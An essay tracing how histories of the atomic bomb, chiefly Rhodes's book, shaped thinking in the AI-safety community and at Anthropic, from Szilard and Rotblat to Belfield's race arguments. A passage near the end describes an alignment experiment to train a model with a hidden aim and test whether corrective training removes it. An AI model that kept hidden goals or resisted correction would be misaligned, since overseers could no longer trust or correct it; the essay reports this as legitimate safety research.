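# Histories of the atomic bomb as reading and self-image inside frontier AI labs

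## The book and the episodes its readers return to

*The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), by the journalist and historian Richard Rhodes, tells how physicists learned to release nuclear energy and how the United States used it to build a weapon. Since 2023, reporters have described it as a favourite book among people who build artificial intelligence (AI), especially at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some of these readers treat the bomb's history as a guide to their own position. Roose (2023) reported from the offices of Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, in *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism*. He wrote that the book was popular with employees and that some of them compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. In August 2026 The Information, a technology news site,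 called the book essential reading at Anthropic.

In *Richard Rhodes*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel told Rhodes that the book had become a "cult classic in AI", and Rhodes replied that he had not known. AI researchers had recommended it to Patel because its early chapters reminded them of their own field. In those chapters, a physicist notices that a chain reaction is possible years before anyone can produce one, and calculations later begin to suggest something enormous. AI researchers have similar numbers in scaling laws, the measured regularities in how a model improves as its makers add size, data and computing power. Some of them extrapolate those curves to human-level intelligence. Patel guessed that these readers saw themselves as being at about page 400 of the book's story.

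### A long book about physicists

The book won a Pulitzer Prize, a National Book Award and a National Book Critics Circle Award. The hardcover has 886 pages. According to NYU Journalism's entry on the book, the story begins well before Los Alamos, with the physics of the early twentieth century. Roughly the first third covers the science. The rest follows the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that the US Army ran from 1942 to build the bomb, and ends with survivors' accounts of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

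Academic historians mostly admired Rhodes's book, but Barton Hacker, reviewing it for *The American Historical Review* in 1990, objected that it gives many more pages to experiments than to the building of production plants, although the project rivalled the prewar American car industry in size. Institutions appear mainly as obstacles to physicists. Generals and contractors spent most of the money and made many of the decisions, but Rhodes's leading characters are scientists, who have ideas, worry about them, write letters and quarrel. This focus probably has something to do with the book's following among researchers, though this is inference, and none of the reports about AI labs makes the connection.

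### Szilard, from the patent to the Einstein letter

AI readers bring up Leo Szilard more than any other scientist except Oppenheimer. Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany in 1933. Rhodes opens the book that September at a London street crossing, where Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits a nucleus frees two more, which split other nuclei, so the number of splits doubles with each generation. Rhodes told Patel that in most modern bombs about eighty generations are enough to destroy a city. The arithmetic supports this, since eighty doublings split about 10²⁴ atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, in about a millionth of a second.

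Szilard did not know which element would do this, but he patented the idea in 1934. Parts of the patent were wrong, as the historian Alex Wellerstein and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explain. Szilard, a refugee without a steady post, decided by himself that the unproven idea was too dangerous to publish. The British War Office saw no reason for secrecy, so in 1936 he assigned the patent to the Admiralty, which agreed to keep it secret. No government had a nuclear programme or wanted one at the time.

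The missing element turned out to be uranium. In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could break it apart. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out what had happened, and the process soon became known as fission. Nobody hid the discovery, and it made headlines around the world. Rhodes likes to tell how the physicist Luis Alvarez read the news in a barber's chair at Berkeley, ran out with his hair half cut and reproduced the effect with off-the-shelf equipment.

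A chain reaction was possible only if fission released spare neutrons, and in early 1939 Szilard tried to persuade the few groups able to measure this to keep their results to themselves. Enrico Fermi in New York reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, which ended the embargo because it needed every competent laboratory to take part. In April Joliot's group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The figure was too high, but it made a chain reaction look likely, and within days two German scientists had written to their War Office about a new explosive. American physicists organised a voluntary system of withholding papers in 1940, and the graphite measurements they withheld under it later became a favourite example for advocates of secrecy at AI labs.

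After failing to stop the information from spreading, Szilard drafted the August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed and a go-between delivered in October. It warned that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was close, that extremely powerful bombs might follow and that Germany might be interested. The computer scientist Boaz Barak opens his notes on the book, *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory), with a passage from the letter. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, John Mark Hansen, a political scientist in Chicago, calls the letter the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility and credits it with launching the crash programme.

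Einstein's letter gets too much credit. Its immediate result was a committee with a first budget of $6,000. Rhodes told Patel that the United States lagged behind Britain, where two refugee physicists, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need only about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235. Rhodes puts the real figure nearer 125 pounds, which is still a small object. Frisch and Peierls added that they could think of no shelter against such a weapon and that the only protection would be the threat to answer in kind, thus describing nuclear deterrence five years before there was a bomb. British conclusions built on their work did more than Einstein's letter to persuade Washington to act in 1941.

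### Bohr's proposal and Rotblat's exit

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose model of the nucleus had made fission understandable, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos soon after. He did not think he was needed there for the physics, and was mainly concerned about the Soviet Union. Its physicists were good and the principle behind the bomb was public, so he thought an American monopoly could only be short. He proposed that Roosevelt and Churchill tell Stalin about the project before they used the bomb, without handing over any designs. He wanted to open talks on joint control while the Soviets still had grounds to believe the offer, since an approach made after the bomb had been used would look like a threat.

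Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly. Churchill could not see why a new weapon should change the rules of diplomacy, and he thought Bohr was a security risk. Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr in August. But in September the two leaders agreed at Hyde Park to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked to the Russians, and Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr ought to be locked up. By then the Soviet Union had at least one agent inside Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, so Stalin was learning about the bomb anyway, without the diplomatic gesture Bohr had hoped would accompany the news. No one can know whether Stalin would have responded to such a gesture with anything except a faster programme, and historians who think Bohr was naive have a case.

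Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany no longer had a serious bomb programme, he asked to go home. Rhodes, speaking from memory to Patel, placed the departure in May 1945, after the German surrender. Rotblat's 1985 memoir in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* dates it to December 1944, while the war in Europe was still on. The five-month difference matters, since by his own dating Rotblat left because his side was no longer in a race.

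Rhodes says no other scientist left for that reason, and Patel asked him why. Rhodes answered by citing Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian at Los Alamos who remembered that physics had once felt almost like a spiritual quest and had now reached its darkest part. This describes the mood well but doesn't really explain why people stayed. Rotblat's memoir is more direct. Colleagues told him that they were curious whether the bomb would work, or that it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some kept quiet because they feared for their careers. An AI researcher who says he would stop if the race turned out to be imaginary can cite only one scientist who did so among the many who stayed.

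### Chicago, June and July 1945

Organised dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Szilard was chief physicist. According to Hansen, the main work moved elsewhere from 1943, which gave the Chicago scientists time to think about what would follow. In the spring of 1945 Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, and Byrnes refused to pass it to President Truman.

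In June a committee under the German émigré James Franck tried again through official channels. Franck had a particular reason to care, because he had served in the First World War as an officer in the unit that brought chlorine gas to the battlefield, and he came to regret it deeply. The Franck Report, which Szilard co-wrote, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race and wreck the chance of international control, and that secrecy would preserve the American lead for a few years at most. It urged a demonstration of the bomb before any use on a city. Four physicists advising the government, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, rejected the idea. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes their verdict: "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

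Szilard turned to a petition. In the version of 3 July, quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman to rule out their use in the current phase of the war. He sent it to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering note (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*) reminding them how widely people condemned Germans for their silence under the Nazis. He then softened the demand to get more signatures. In the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender, and that even then the President weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

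Gene Dannen, who transcribed the copy of the petition in the National Archives, lists Szilard and 69 co-signers. Another transcription of Szilard's text has 68 names, and the museum estimates between 65 and 150 for all drafts at all sites. Dannen's list includes a few eminent people, such as the physicist Eugene Wigner, but many of the job titles are "Junior Chemist" or "Research Assistant". The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the military stopped it, saying its wording implied that a usable bomb existed. It hardly circulated at Los Alamos, where Edward Teller had meant to pass it around until Oppenheimer talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics of that kind. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

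The petition then went from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols and on to General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project. Groves held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Afterwards Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard and found none. The junior signers had less protection. Two lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often note when they left the project. Dannen concludes from this that officials used the lists for retaliation. Few signers kept working in the weapons industry; many failed to get clearance, and others no longer wanted the work.

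### Oppenheimer's remark and the claim of inevitability

Rhodes named the first part of his book, "Profound and Necessary Truth", after Oppenheimer's remark that the deep things in science are found not because they are useful but "because it was possible to find them". Readers tend to take this as a law of history. If a discovery comes as soon as it is possible, no individual can prevent it by abstaining, and a scientist who holds back changes only who gets the credit. The same reasoning is easily extended to building the bomb, and then to using it on Hiroshima. *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay on the website of the venture investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), finds this idea in the 2023 film about Oppenheimer, where everything "became inevitable once the technology was built."

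Taken literally, the remark covers much less, because it is only about finding things out. Fission fits it well, since two chemists came upon it while looking for something else and Alvarez could repeat it in an afternoon. A bomb had to be built, and someone had to pay for isotope plants on the scale of a national industry. Germany, where fission was discovered, never did. Using the bomb on a city took a further decision, which Szilard still thought was open in July 1945.

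Rhodes himself separates these claims. *Nová moc, stará vina*, a Czech review of the book's new translation in Aktuálně.cz, reports that he considers the discovery of fission inevitable given the state of physics. He was a little more guarded about the bomb, telling Patel that without the war it would have been "essentially inevitable", though perhaps on a slower schedule, because every country with the necessary industry began thinking about it once news of fission was out. The slower schedule is a large concession, at least to anyone worried about whether institutions will be ready in time.

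Oppenheimer's other famous line, from the 1954 hearing that cost him his clearance, is sometimes used the same way. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it after the technical success. But this describes a habit among scientists, which they are not compelled to follow, and Rotblat did not share it.

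### Five lessons, and episodes for and against them

The lessons AI readers take from this history can be grouped, somewhat artificially, into five. There is evidence in the history for and against each.

Dread is the lesson that people building a technology that could destroy civilisation should fear it, and should keep that fear in mind as they work. The episode closest to the concerns of AI researchers dates from 1942, when physicists wondered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. That would have been an existential risk in the strict sense, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to Common Dreams, Compton recalled thinking that if the danger was real, nobody must ever make these bombs. His colleagues calculated that the fire could not sustain itself. The longer record also counts against dread, or at least against fatalism.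 Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb* reviews Wellerstein's study of Truman, in which the President accepts responsibility for the attacks on Japan, then opposes any further use and helps make non-use the norm. That norm has held for eighty-one years, but moderate luck could also explain this, so the record doesn't settle how afraid the builders should have been.

These readers use "responsibility" to mean that the makers of a technology should try to shape what others do with it, and that they can. The Franck Report is one of the century's best examples of scientists acting on that duty. The petition is discouraging evidence about whether they can succeed, since seventy people with inside knowledge could not get a two-page document to the President. When Oppenheimer later told Truman that he had blood on his hands, Truman reminded him that the President had made the decision to drop the bombs.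 Hansen responds by pointing to the scientists' later lobbying for civilian control of atomic energy, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the campaigns for test bans. He believes that these efforts helped keep Hiroshima and Nagasaki the only uses of nuclear weapons in war. That may be right, but most of this influence came after the weapon existed, and the scientists gained it by acting publicly as citizens.

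The third lesson, inevitability, is that a technology which is possible and valuable will arrive whatever any one person or group does. Joliot's refusal in 1939 is strong evidence for it, because several laboratories were within weeks of each other on the same measurement and silence in New York achieved almost nothing. Germany's failure to build a bomb counts against it. The lesson matters because it supports an argument for participation, that careful people should build a dangerous technology because otherwise less careful people will build it without them. In 1942 that argument rested on the factual claim that Hitler might be ahead. The claim turned out to be false, and only Rotblat acted on learning this.

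The lesson of secrecy is that those who hold dangerous technical knowledge should keep it from rivals, even at a cost to science. The withheld graphite results are the standard case for it. Bohr argued, however, that secrecy between allies leads to the arms race it is supposed to delay. Secrecy can also alert rivals. Patel recalled from the book that the Russians guessed at an American project when the leading physicists, chemists and metallurgists stopped publishing. Within the project, Groves allowed each worker to know only what the job required, so only a small group at any site knew enough to consider signing Szilard's petition. The rule protected the design from some spies, but it also excluded most of the people whose work had made the bomb possible from the decision to use it.

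State partnership, the last of the five, is the lesson that a technology of this power must be developed with, or under, a national government. The Einstein letter is the obvious precedent, and the economics support the lesson, because no university could have built the plants at Oak Ridge. Szilard's experience after writing the letter is the obvious warning. He brought the government in to be ready for a German bomb, but six years later it had a bomb, no German rival, and no procedure by which he could object. He had influence while officials needed his knowledge, but once the Army had the physics and the factories, it treated his views as a security matter.

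### What would count as evidence

With so many lessons available, it proves little that a lab's employees read the book. Four grades of evidence are worth keeping apart.

The lowest is a report that someone read or liked the book. Next comes a stated comparison, in which someone says that he or a colleague resembles Szilard or Oppenheimer, or that the present resembles 1939. People make such comparisons without having read Rhodes, particularly since the film. Roose's article shows how easy it is to confuse the two. He reports the comparison with Oppenheimer in one sentence and mentions the book's popularity in a parenthesis straight after, but he does not write that the same employees made the comparison and read the book, or that the book gave them the idea.

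A stated lesson is stronger evidence. The reader draws a conclusion from the history, for example that labs should guard their research as the physicists came to guard theirs, and the conclusion is definite enough to check against the events. The strongest evidence is a change in conduct traced to that lesson. This requires a decision made after the reading and a statement linking the two from someone in a position to know. There should also be some reason to think that money, competition or an earlier conviction would not have led to the same decision anyway. That is hard to establish, because people who already feared what they were building had good reason to pick up a book about Szilard.

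## How AI safety researchers took up the bomb's history, 2015 to 2022

Researchers who worried about AI were studying the atomic scientists by 2014, nine years before Roose visited Anthropic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, works on the danger that AI systems could become more capable than people and escape their control. It was looking into earlier attempts to prevent a predicted disaster, and Katja Grace was studying Leo Szilard for it. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, from April 2014, she asked the nuclear historian how Szilard had meant his chain-reaction patent to help, since a patent usually makes an idea more public. Over the next eight years, at least four texts from this community drew on the bomb's history, and two of them rely heavily on Rhodes.

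### Whether Szilard's foresight reduced the danger

Grace's 72-page study came out in October 2015. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), people had cited Szilard as someone who predicted a highly disruptive technology years ahead and successfully acted to reduce the risk. Grace investigated whether that was true. The question mattered to people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing harm, because they were attempting the same thing and might be wasting their time if nobody had ever reduced a danger by working on it a decade early.

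Grace worked from primary and secondary sources and two interviews, and MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions. She found that Szilard predicted well but that his actions achieved less. He predicted the chain reaction, bombs with thousands of times the force of any then in use, and their possible importance in the war with Germany. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His campaign against publication got physicists to withhold sensitive results, and Grace judged that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes. But the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The Einstein letter led to a committee that doesn't appear to have caused the later American acceleration.

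Two facts in Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) make these results look even more modest. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau independently thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, so Szilard's silence protected less than he supposed. Soviet physicists also published accurate graphite measurements in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without the Germans noticing, so it isn't clear that Germany would have gained from the American figures Szilard helped suppress.

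Grace also wrote a companion study for MIRI on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. AI Impacts, a research group she had helped to found, later looked for more cases. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 leads, none clearly as prescient as Szilard's efforts. The search took only 10 to 20 hours, so better examples may exist. But the best precedent the community had found was one man with a mixed record, and a success rate can't be estimated from a single case.

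### Fermi's ten per cent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used the physicists for a different purpose. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that people couldn't sensibly put off safety work until they saw a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, was close, because no sign would ever be clear enough.

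His title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish more than they fear wasting effort, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave. He expected every warning about AGI to remain open to dispute.

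Yudkowsky also thought experts would fail to see it coming. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky believed Fermi had also said, a year after that first estimate, that useful fission energy was fifty years off, but he admitted he had lost the citation.

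The 90 per cent figure comes from Szilard (1968), who recalled in *Reminiscences* that Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. They spoke within weeks of the news of fission, before anyone had measured the spare neutrons, so ten per cent was not an absurd estimate. Rabi objected to treating it as small enough to ignore. The episode therefore supports Yudkowsky's advice to start early better than it supports his claim that experts can't forecast.

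Ord draws the same distinction from another of Szilard's recollections. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while he himself thought it conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Ord noticed AI researchers and safety specialists talking past each other in this way, including at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

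Yudkowsky's other evidence from physics is weaker. Fermi was already working out reactor layouts in July 1939, which seems hard to reconcile with the fifty-year remark. Yudkowsky also quotes Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and compares him to an engineer too absorbed in this year's laborious tools to imagine better ones. But Ord cites evidence that Rutherford privately warned a War Office minister about atomic energy and may have wanted to discourage people from trying. If so, the remark is poor evidence of what he expected. Szilard is also a counterexample, since Grace found that he made several good predictions from outside the established laboratories. Yudkowsky accepts that such people exist, but says nobody else would know which of them to believe.

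Yudkowsky doesn't name Rhodes when he tells the Fermi story. He may have read the exchange with Rabi in Rhodes's history, which includes it, but Szilard's memoir is an equally possible source.

### Belfield's two mistaken races

By 2022 some in the community worried more about acting on a false alarm than about acting too late. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) relied mainly on two books, Rhodes's history and *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst in the late 1950s who later leaked the Pentagon Papers.

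Haydn Belfield's argument begins with Szilard and other refugees from Hitler, who pressed for an American bomb project and then worked on it because they thought Germany might get the bomb first. They were wrong, because in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme, which would have taken three or four years and used materials and workers that the arms factories needed. There was therefore no German bomb for the American one to deter. Belfield thinks the scientists' main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade. He suggests that international control might have had a better chance if the weapons had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953.

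Belfield takes a second case from Ellsberg's experience. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg, who as a schoolboy had written an essay against nuclear weapons, worked long weeks on how to deter such an attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, against about forty American ones. Belfield thinks the reaction to this imaginary "missile gap" brought the missile build-up forward by around five years.

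Belfield then applied the pattern to AI. People who fear AGI might become convinced that a reckless rival had a real chance of building it first, and might then support a national sprint. A sprint that took the same share of American output as the Manhattan Project at its peak, about 0.4 per cent, would have cost some $84 billion a year. If the rival wasn't racing, the sprint would mainly bring AGI sooner, with its safety problems unsolved. Belfield thought the most likely version was an American project prompted by fear of a Chinese one.

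He recommends making sure there is a race before joining or advocating one, for instance by tracking computing power, government spending and top researchers who stop publishing. He also advises caution about secrecy, which in both his cases helped keep the mistaken belief in a race alive and sideline people who doubted it. Finally, he argues that experts should not give up their power too easily, because a sprint needs both their advocacy and their labour.

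Belfield recognized people he knew in these books. Ellsberg recalled that he and another young analyst declined RAND's generous retirement plan because they doubted they would live to collect, and Belfield wrote that he had heard people concerned with AI say the same about pensions. Belfield, who had read Rhodes, was thus comparing AI people with the bomb's scientists a year before Roose's article, though he meant it as a warning.

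The essay's subtitle refers to "the tragedy of the Einstein letter", but the letter is the wrong document to blame. Ord's figures support Grace's finding about it. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years after the letter and $1.8 billion in the three years after that. Scientists did help bring about the increase, but they did so in 1941, using the British findings in the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, had simply filed the report. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew in from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence what the report contained, and the two took the case to Washington. Belfield's claim about advocacy still holds if it is applied to Oliphant and Lawrence instead of the scientists behind the letter.

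### What Ord took from Rhodes

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked more broadly what the making of the bomb can teach people developing AI or other technologies on that scale. He treated the war as a natural experiment, since all five major powers attempted a bomb. He broke the work into prerequisites, such as uranium supply or reactor design, and graded each by how long it took and how many programmes failed at it. He cites Rhodes throughout and recommends the book to anyone who wants a sense of how much depended on individuals.

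Two of Ord's lessons bear directly on AI. Key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes within roughly two months to two years, despite wartime security. A lab that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would therefore have almost no time to do the safety work before others caught up. Ord also questions how the physicists ruled out the possibility that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Their answer was right, but in 1954, with more knowledge and more time, Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons for the Castle Bravo test, and the actual yield was three times as large. He would have liked a separate team to argue the case against going ahead.

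Ord relies so heavily on Rhodes's book that he repeats a doubtful story from it. He writes that the demand for unconditional surrender, which made Japan's surrender harder to obtain, began as a slip of Roosevelt's tongue in January 1943. But Churchill had used the phrase in a report four days earlier, and Roosevelt probably had notes in front of him that contained it, so the story is a poor example of a small mistake with enormous consequences.

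### 1939, 1942 and late 1944

Ord's report also provides the best evidence for testing Belfield's argument, which is stronger for some dates than for others. In 1939 the fear of Germany was well founded. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and a War Office project followed at once, while the US government had no comparable effort until October. Germany also had the industry, and later spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The Germans had not given up in 1939, so no informant could have reported that they had. Ord concludes that racing them was reasonable. Belfield nearly agrees, calling the scientists arguably right given what they knew.

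By 1942 the belief no longer matched the facts. German physicists detected a net gain of neutrons in a trial reactor in April, three months before the Americans, but did not use the result to argue for a much larger effort. Germany decided against a crash programme in June. Groves took over the American project in September, so serious American spending began about three months after Germany had dropped out. The Allied physicists had no way to learn this, and their governments hardly tried. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the programme they feared while going to such trouble to sabotage its heavy water.

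This ignorance did some harm. After their own reactor ran in December 1942, the Americans feared that Germany had been running one for years and might have stored enough radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 leading physicists had begun their own theoretical work on such poisons, and they stopped only when further analysis made such a German attack look unlikely. The episode illustrates Belfield's first recommendation very well.

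Ord thinks accurate news of the German programme before 1942 would probably have sped up the American one. He also thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their programme if they had known in 1942 what the Americans were doing. He says only that some American scientists might have quit if they had heard that the Germans had halted theirs. It is good advice to find out whether there is a race before deciding to join it, but following that advice won't necessarily slow the race.

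The scientists' decision to keep working on the bomb is hardest to defend in late 1944. Germany was losing, American agents were following the armies into Europe to look for its bomb programme, and a British colleague had told Joseph Rotblat that there was nothing left to deter. Secrecy explains some of the silence that followed. According to Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, a threat of deportation kept Rotblat from telling others why he was leaving. But none of the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave him for staying depended on a German bomb. Their mistaken belief about Germany's programme explains why they joined much better than why they stayed, and Belfield thinks stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. Someone who joins an AI lab because of a race would need to decide beforehand what evidence would make them leave.

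### From the safety community to the labs

These texts circulated among people who knew one another. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and that was an early source of concern about AI risk. Roose reported in the New York Times in 2023 that many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists, so some had probably come across this material.

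There are personal links too. Yudkowsky's essay cites a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others; Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Belfield thanks Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time. Ord thanks Grace and Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher who has worked at Google and OpenAI. Some of Ord's web references have access dates from early 2016, so he probably drafted much of the report long before it came out.

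None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic read Grace or Belfield, or came to Rhodes through them. Rhodes's book is about physicists and won a Pulitzer, so a scientist could easily have found it without the AI safety movement. And a reader persuaded by Belfield's essay would have joined a lab already doubting the claim that careful people must build AGI before careless ones do.

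## Anthropic in 2023: a popular book and a mood of dread

Kevin Roose visited Anthropic while it was preparing to release Claude 2, a new version of its chatbot. The company had 160 employees, and he spent several weeks at its San Francisco headquarters, according to the notes to Roose and Newton's podcast episode *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023). The New York Times published his article in July 2023. It seems to be the first press report to connect Rhodes's history with a particular AI lab, which it does in one bracketed sentence.

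### Lost sleep and a 20 per cent chance

Roose wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" at Anthropic, though some of the talk was about other things. He felt like a food writer sent to a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff would discuss only food poisoning. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied the passage onto his blog that week, in *Thursday, 13th July 2023*.

One unnamed employee told Roose that he regularly had trouble falling asleep because he was so worried about AI. Another, also unnamed, said over lunch that there was a 20 per cent chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade, which is a little over 2 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. The article gives no reasoning for the figure, which may have been a casual estimate.

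In the same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly gave a similar number for a much milder claim than his employee's. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported that Amodei, speaking at a Fortune conference in Utah on 10 July, guessed that things would go "really well", with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. He set no date, and "go wrong" can include outcomes much less severe than extinction. He sorted AI risks by how soon they might arrive. Bias and misinformation had already arrived. In a couple of years, people might use better models to do serious harm with science and biology. Later, systems able to act for themselves might become hard to stop, which at the extreme was an existential risk. He advised the audience not to "freak out" about this last possibility, because it was not going to happen tomorrow.

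So the chief executive was calmer than at least one of his staff, but neither estimate would have reassured Rabi, who objected when Fermi called a ten per cent chance remote.

The employees who compared themselves to Oppenheimer were thinking of the moral choices that come with a technology that could change history. Oppenheimer is an ambiguous model for those choices, because during the war he sided against colleagues who wanted to restrict the bomb's use, and he warned about the arms race later. Roose didn't report whether the employees had in mind Oppenheimer's wartime achievement or his later regret.

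The comparison is also wrong about who decides. Oppenheimer could advise on whether to use the bomb, but the President made the decision. In 2023 a lab could mostly decide whether to release its own model, and in 2022 Anthropic had held back an early version of Claude. Its staff therefore had more say over their product than Oppenheimer had over the bomb, which left them with less excuse.

### What the worry looked like at work

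Another reporter who was at Anthropic around the same time described the fear as a research task. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, published on 17 July 2023, opens with research scientist Evan Hubinger telling the company's alignment team about his plan to build a model that would lie. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people ask of them.

He planned to train a version of Claude with a hidden aim, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply the usual corrective training, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers, and see whether the hidden aim survived. If it did, the usual training was not enough to remove deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned that the training might remove the hidden aim. Hubinger agreed, but said that result would be hard to interpret, because the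 team could not be sure it had tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

The physicists who feared in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere also turned their fear into a technical problem. Theirs depended on how fast burning air loses heat, which they could calculate, and the answer satisfied most of them. Hubinger's experiment could confirm the fear of deceptive models but do little to dispel it, because a later, more capable model might deceive in ways this one could not. Anthropic's staff had no calculation that could settle the question, which may be part of why their dread lasted.

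### Kaplan's explanation and Mann's calm

Kaplan, who was also Anthropic's chief scientist, told Roose that the company's gloom was unintended and came from watching the models improve. Many people joined thinking that AI mattered but doubting its long-term dangers, and began to worry when the systems proved more capable and improved faster than they had expected.

If Kaplan is right, Rhodes's history was at most a secondary cause of the dread. Kaplan's account can't cover everyone, because many early employees were effective altruists and some of them would have arrived already afraid. Roose saw staff wearing clothing from the movement's conferences and heard them use its jargon, including "x-risk" for existential risk. But these employees' fear also had a source earlier than the book. Patel gives some support to this order, since the AI researchers who sent him to the book had noticed the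 curves in their own field before they recognised them in Rhodes.

Even if a book did not start a fear, it can give people names and scenes for it, and make it respectable by showing that very clever people once had good reason to feel the same way. Knowing whether this happened at Anthropic would require asking employees when they read Rhodes and what they believed beforehand.

Ben Mann, another co-founder, told Roose, "I'm actually not too concerned." He had been "blown away" by Claude's intelligence and empathy when he first talked to it, and he expected language models to do far more good than harm. He thought the company understood what could go wrong and had built safeguards to be proud of.

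Mann's calm fits a little awkwardly in an article about the "white-hot center" of doomerism, but it is compatible with the dread Roose heard from others. People can spend all day discussing a disaster that they expect to avoid, as airline safety engineers do. The employee who saw a 20 per cent chance of humanity being destroyed within the decade still thought it much more likely to survive. People at Anthropic talked about their dread a lot, but that is weak evidence of how many of them expected the worst.

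### Doubts about sincerity

Roose reported that some critics in 2023 suspected the labs of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful. The critics had grounds for suspicion, because a leaked fund-raising document had suggested that Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. A company seeking that much money benefits if investors believe its product could change the world, and its engineers' fear can help persuade them.

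It would be odd for employees to fake insomnia for a sales campaign, but those who confide in a visiting journalist know they may be quoted. Stronger evidence that the dread was sincere came in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he denied the warning was a marketing stunt. According to Fortune (2026), two current employees publicly backed some of his claims, including Hubinger, who by then led the company's alignment science.

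Hubinger's estimate was more cautious than Coxon's wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as putting the chance of such an outcome at ">10% within the next decade", which is several years longer than Coxon allowed. People at Anthropic were saying something close to this in 2023, but now a senior employee was saying it under his own name.

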